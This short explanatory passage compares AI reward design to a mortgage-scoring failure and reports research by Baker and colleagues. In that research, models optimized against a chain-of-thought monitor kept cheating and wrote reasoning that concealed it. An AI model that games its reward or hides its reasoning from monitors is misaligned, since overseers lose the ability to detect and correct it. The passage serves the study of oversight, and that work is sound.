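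AI developers can also repeat the mortgage investors' mistake. A score that looked accurate while loan officers were checking applicants failed once the officers stopped, and a reward can look sound only because people are still reading a model's work. Developers need a check that they don't train the model on. Vaid describes 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor to the reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.
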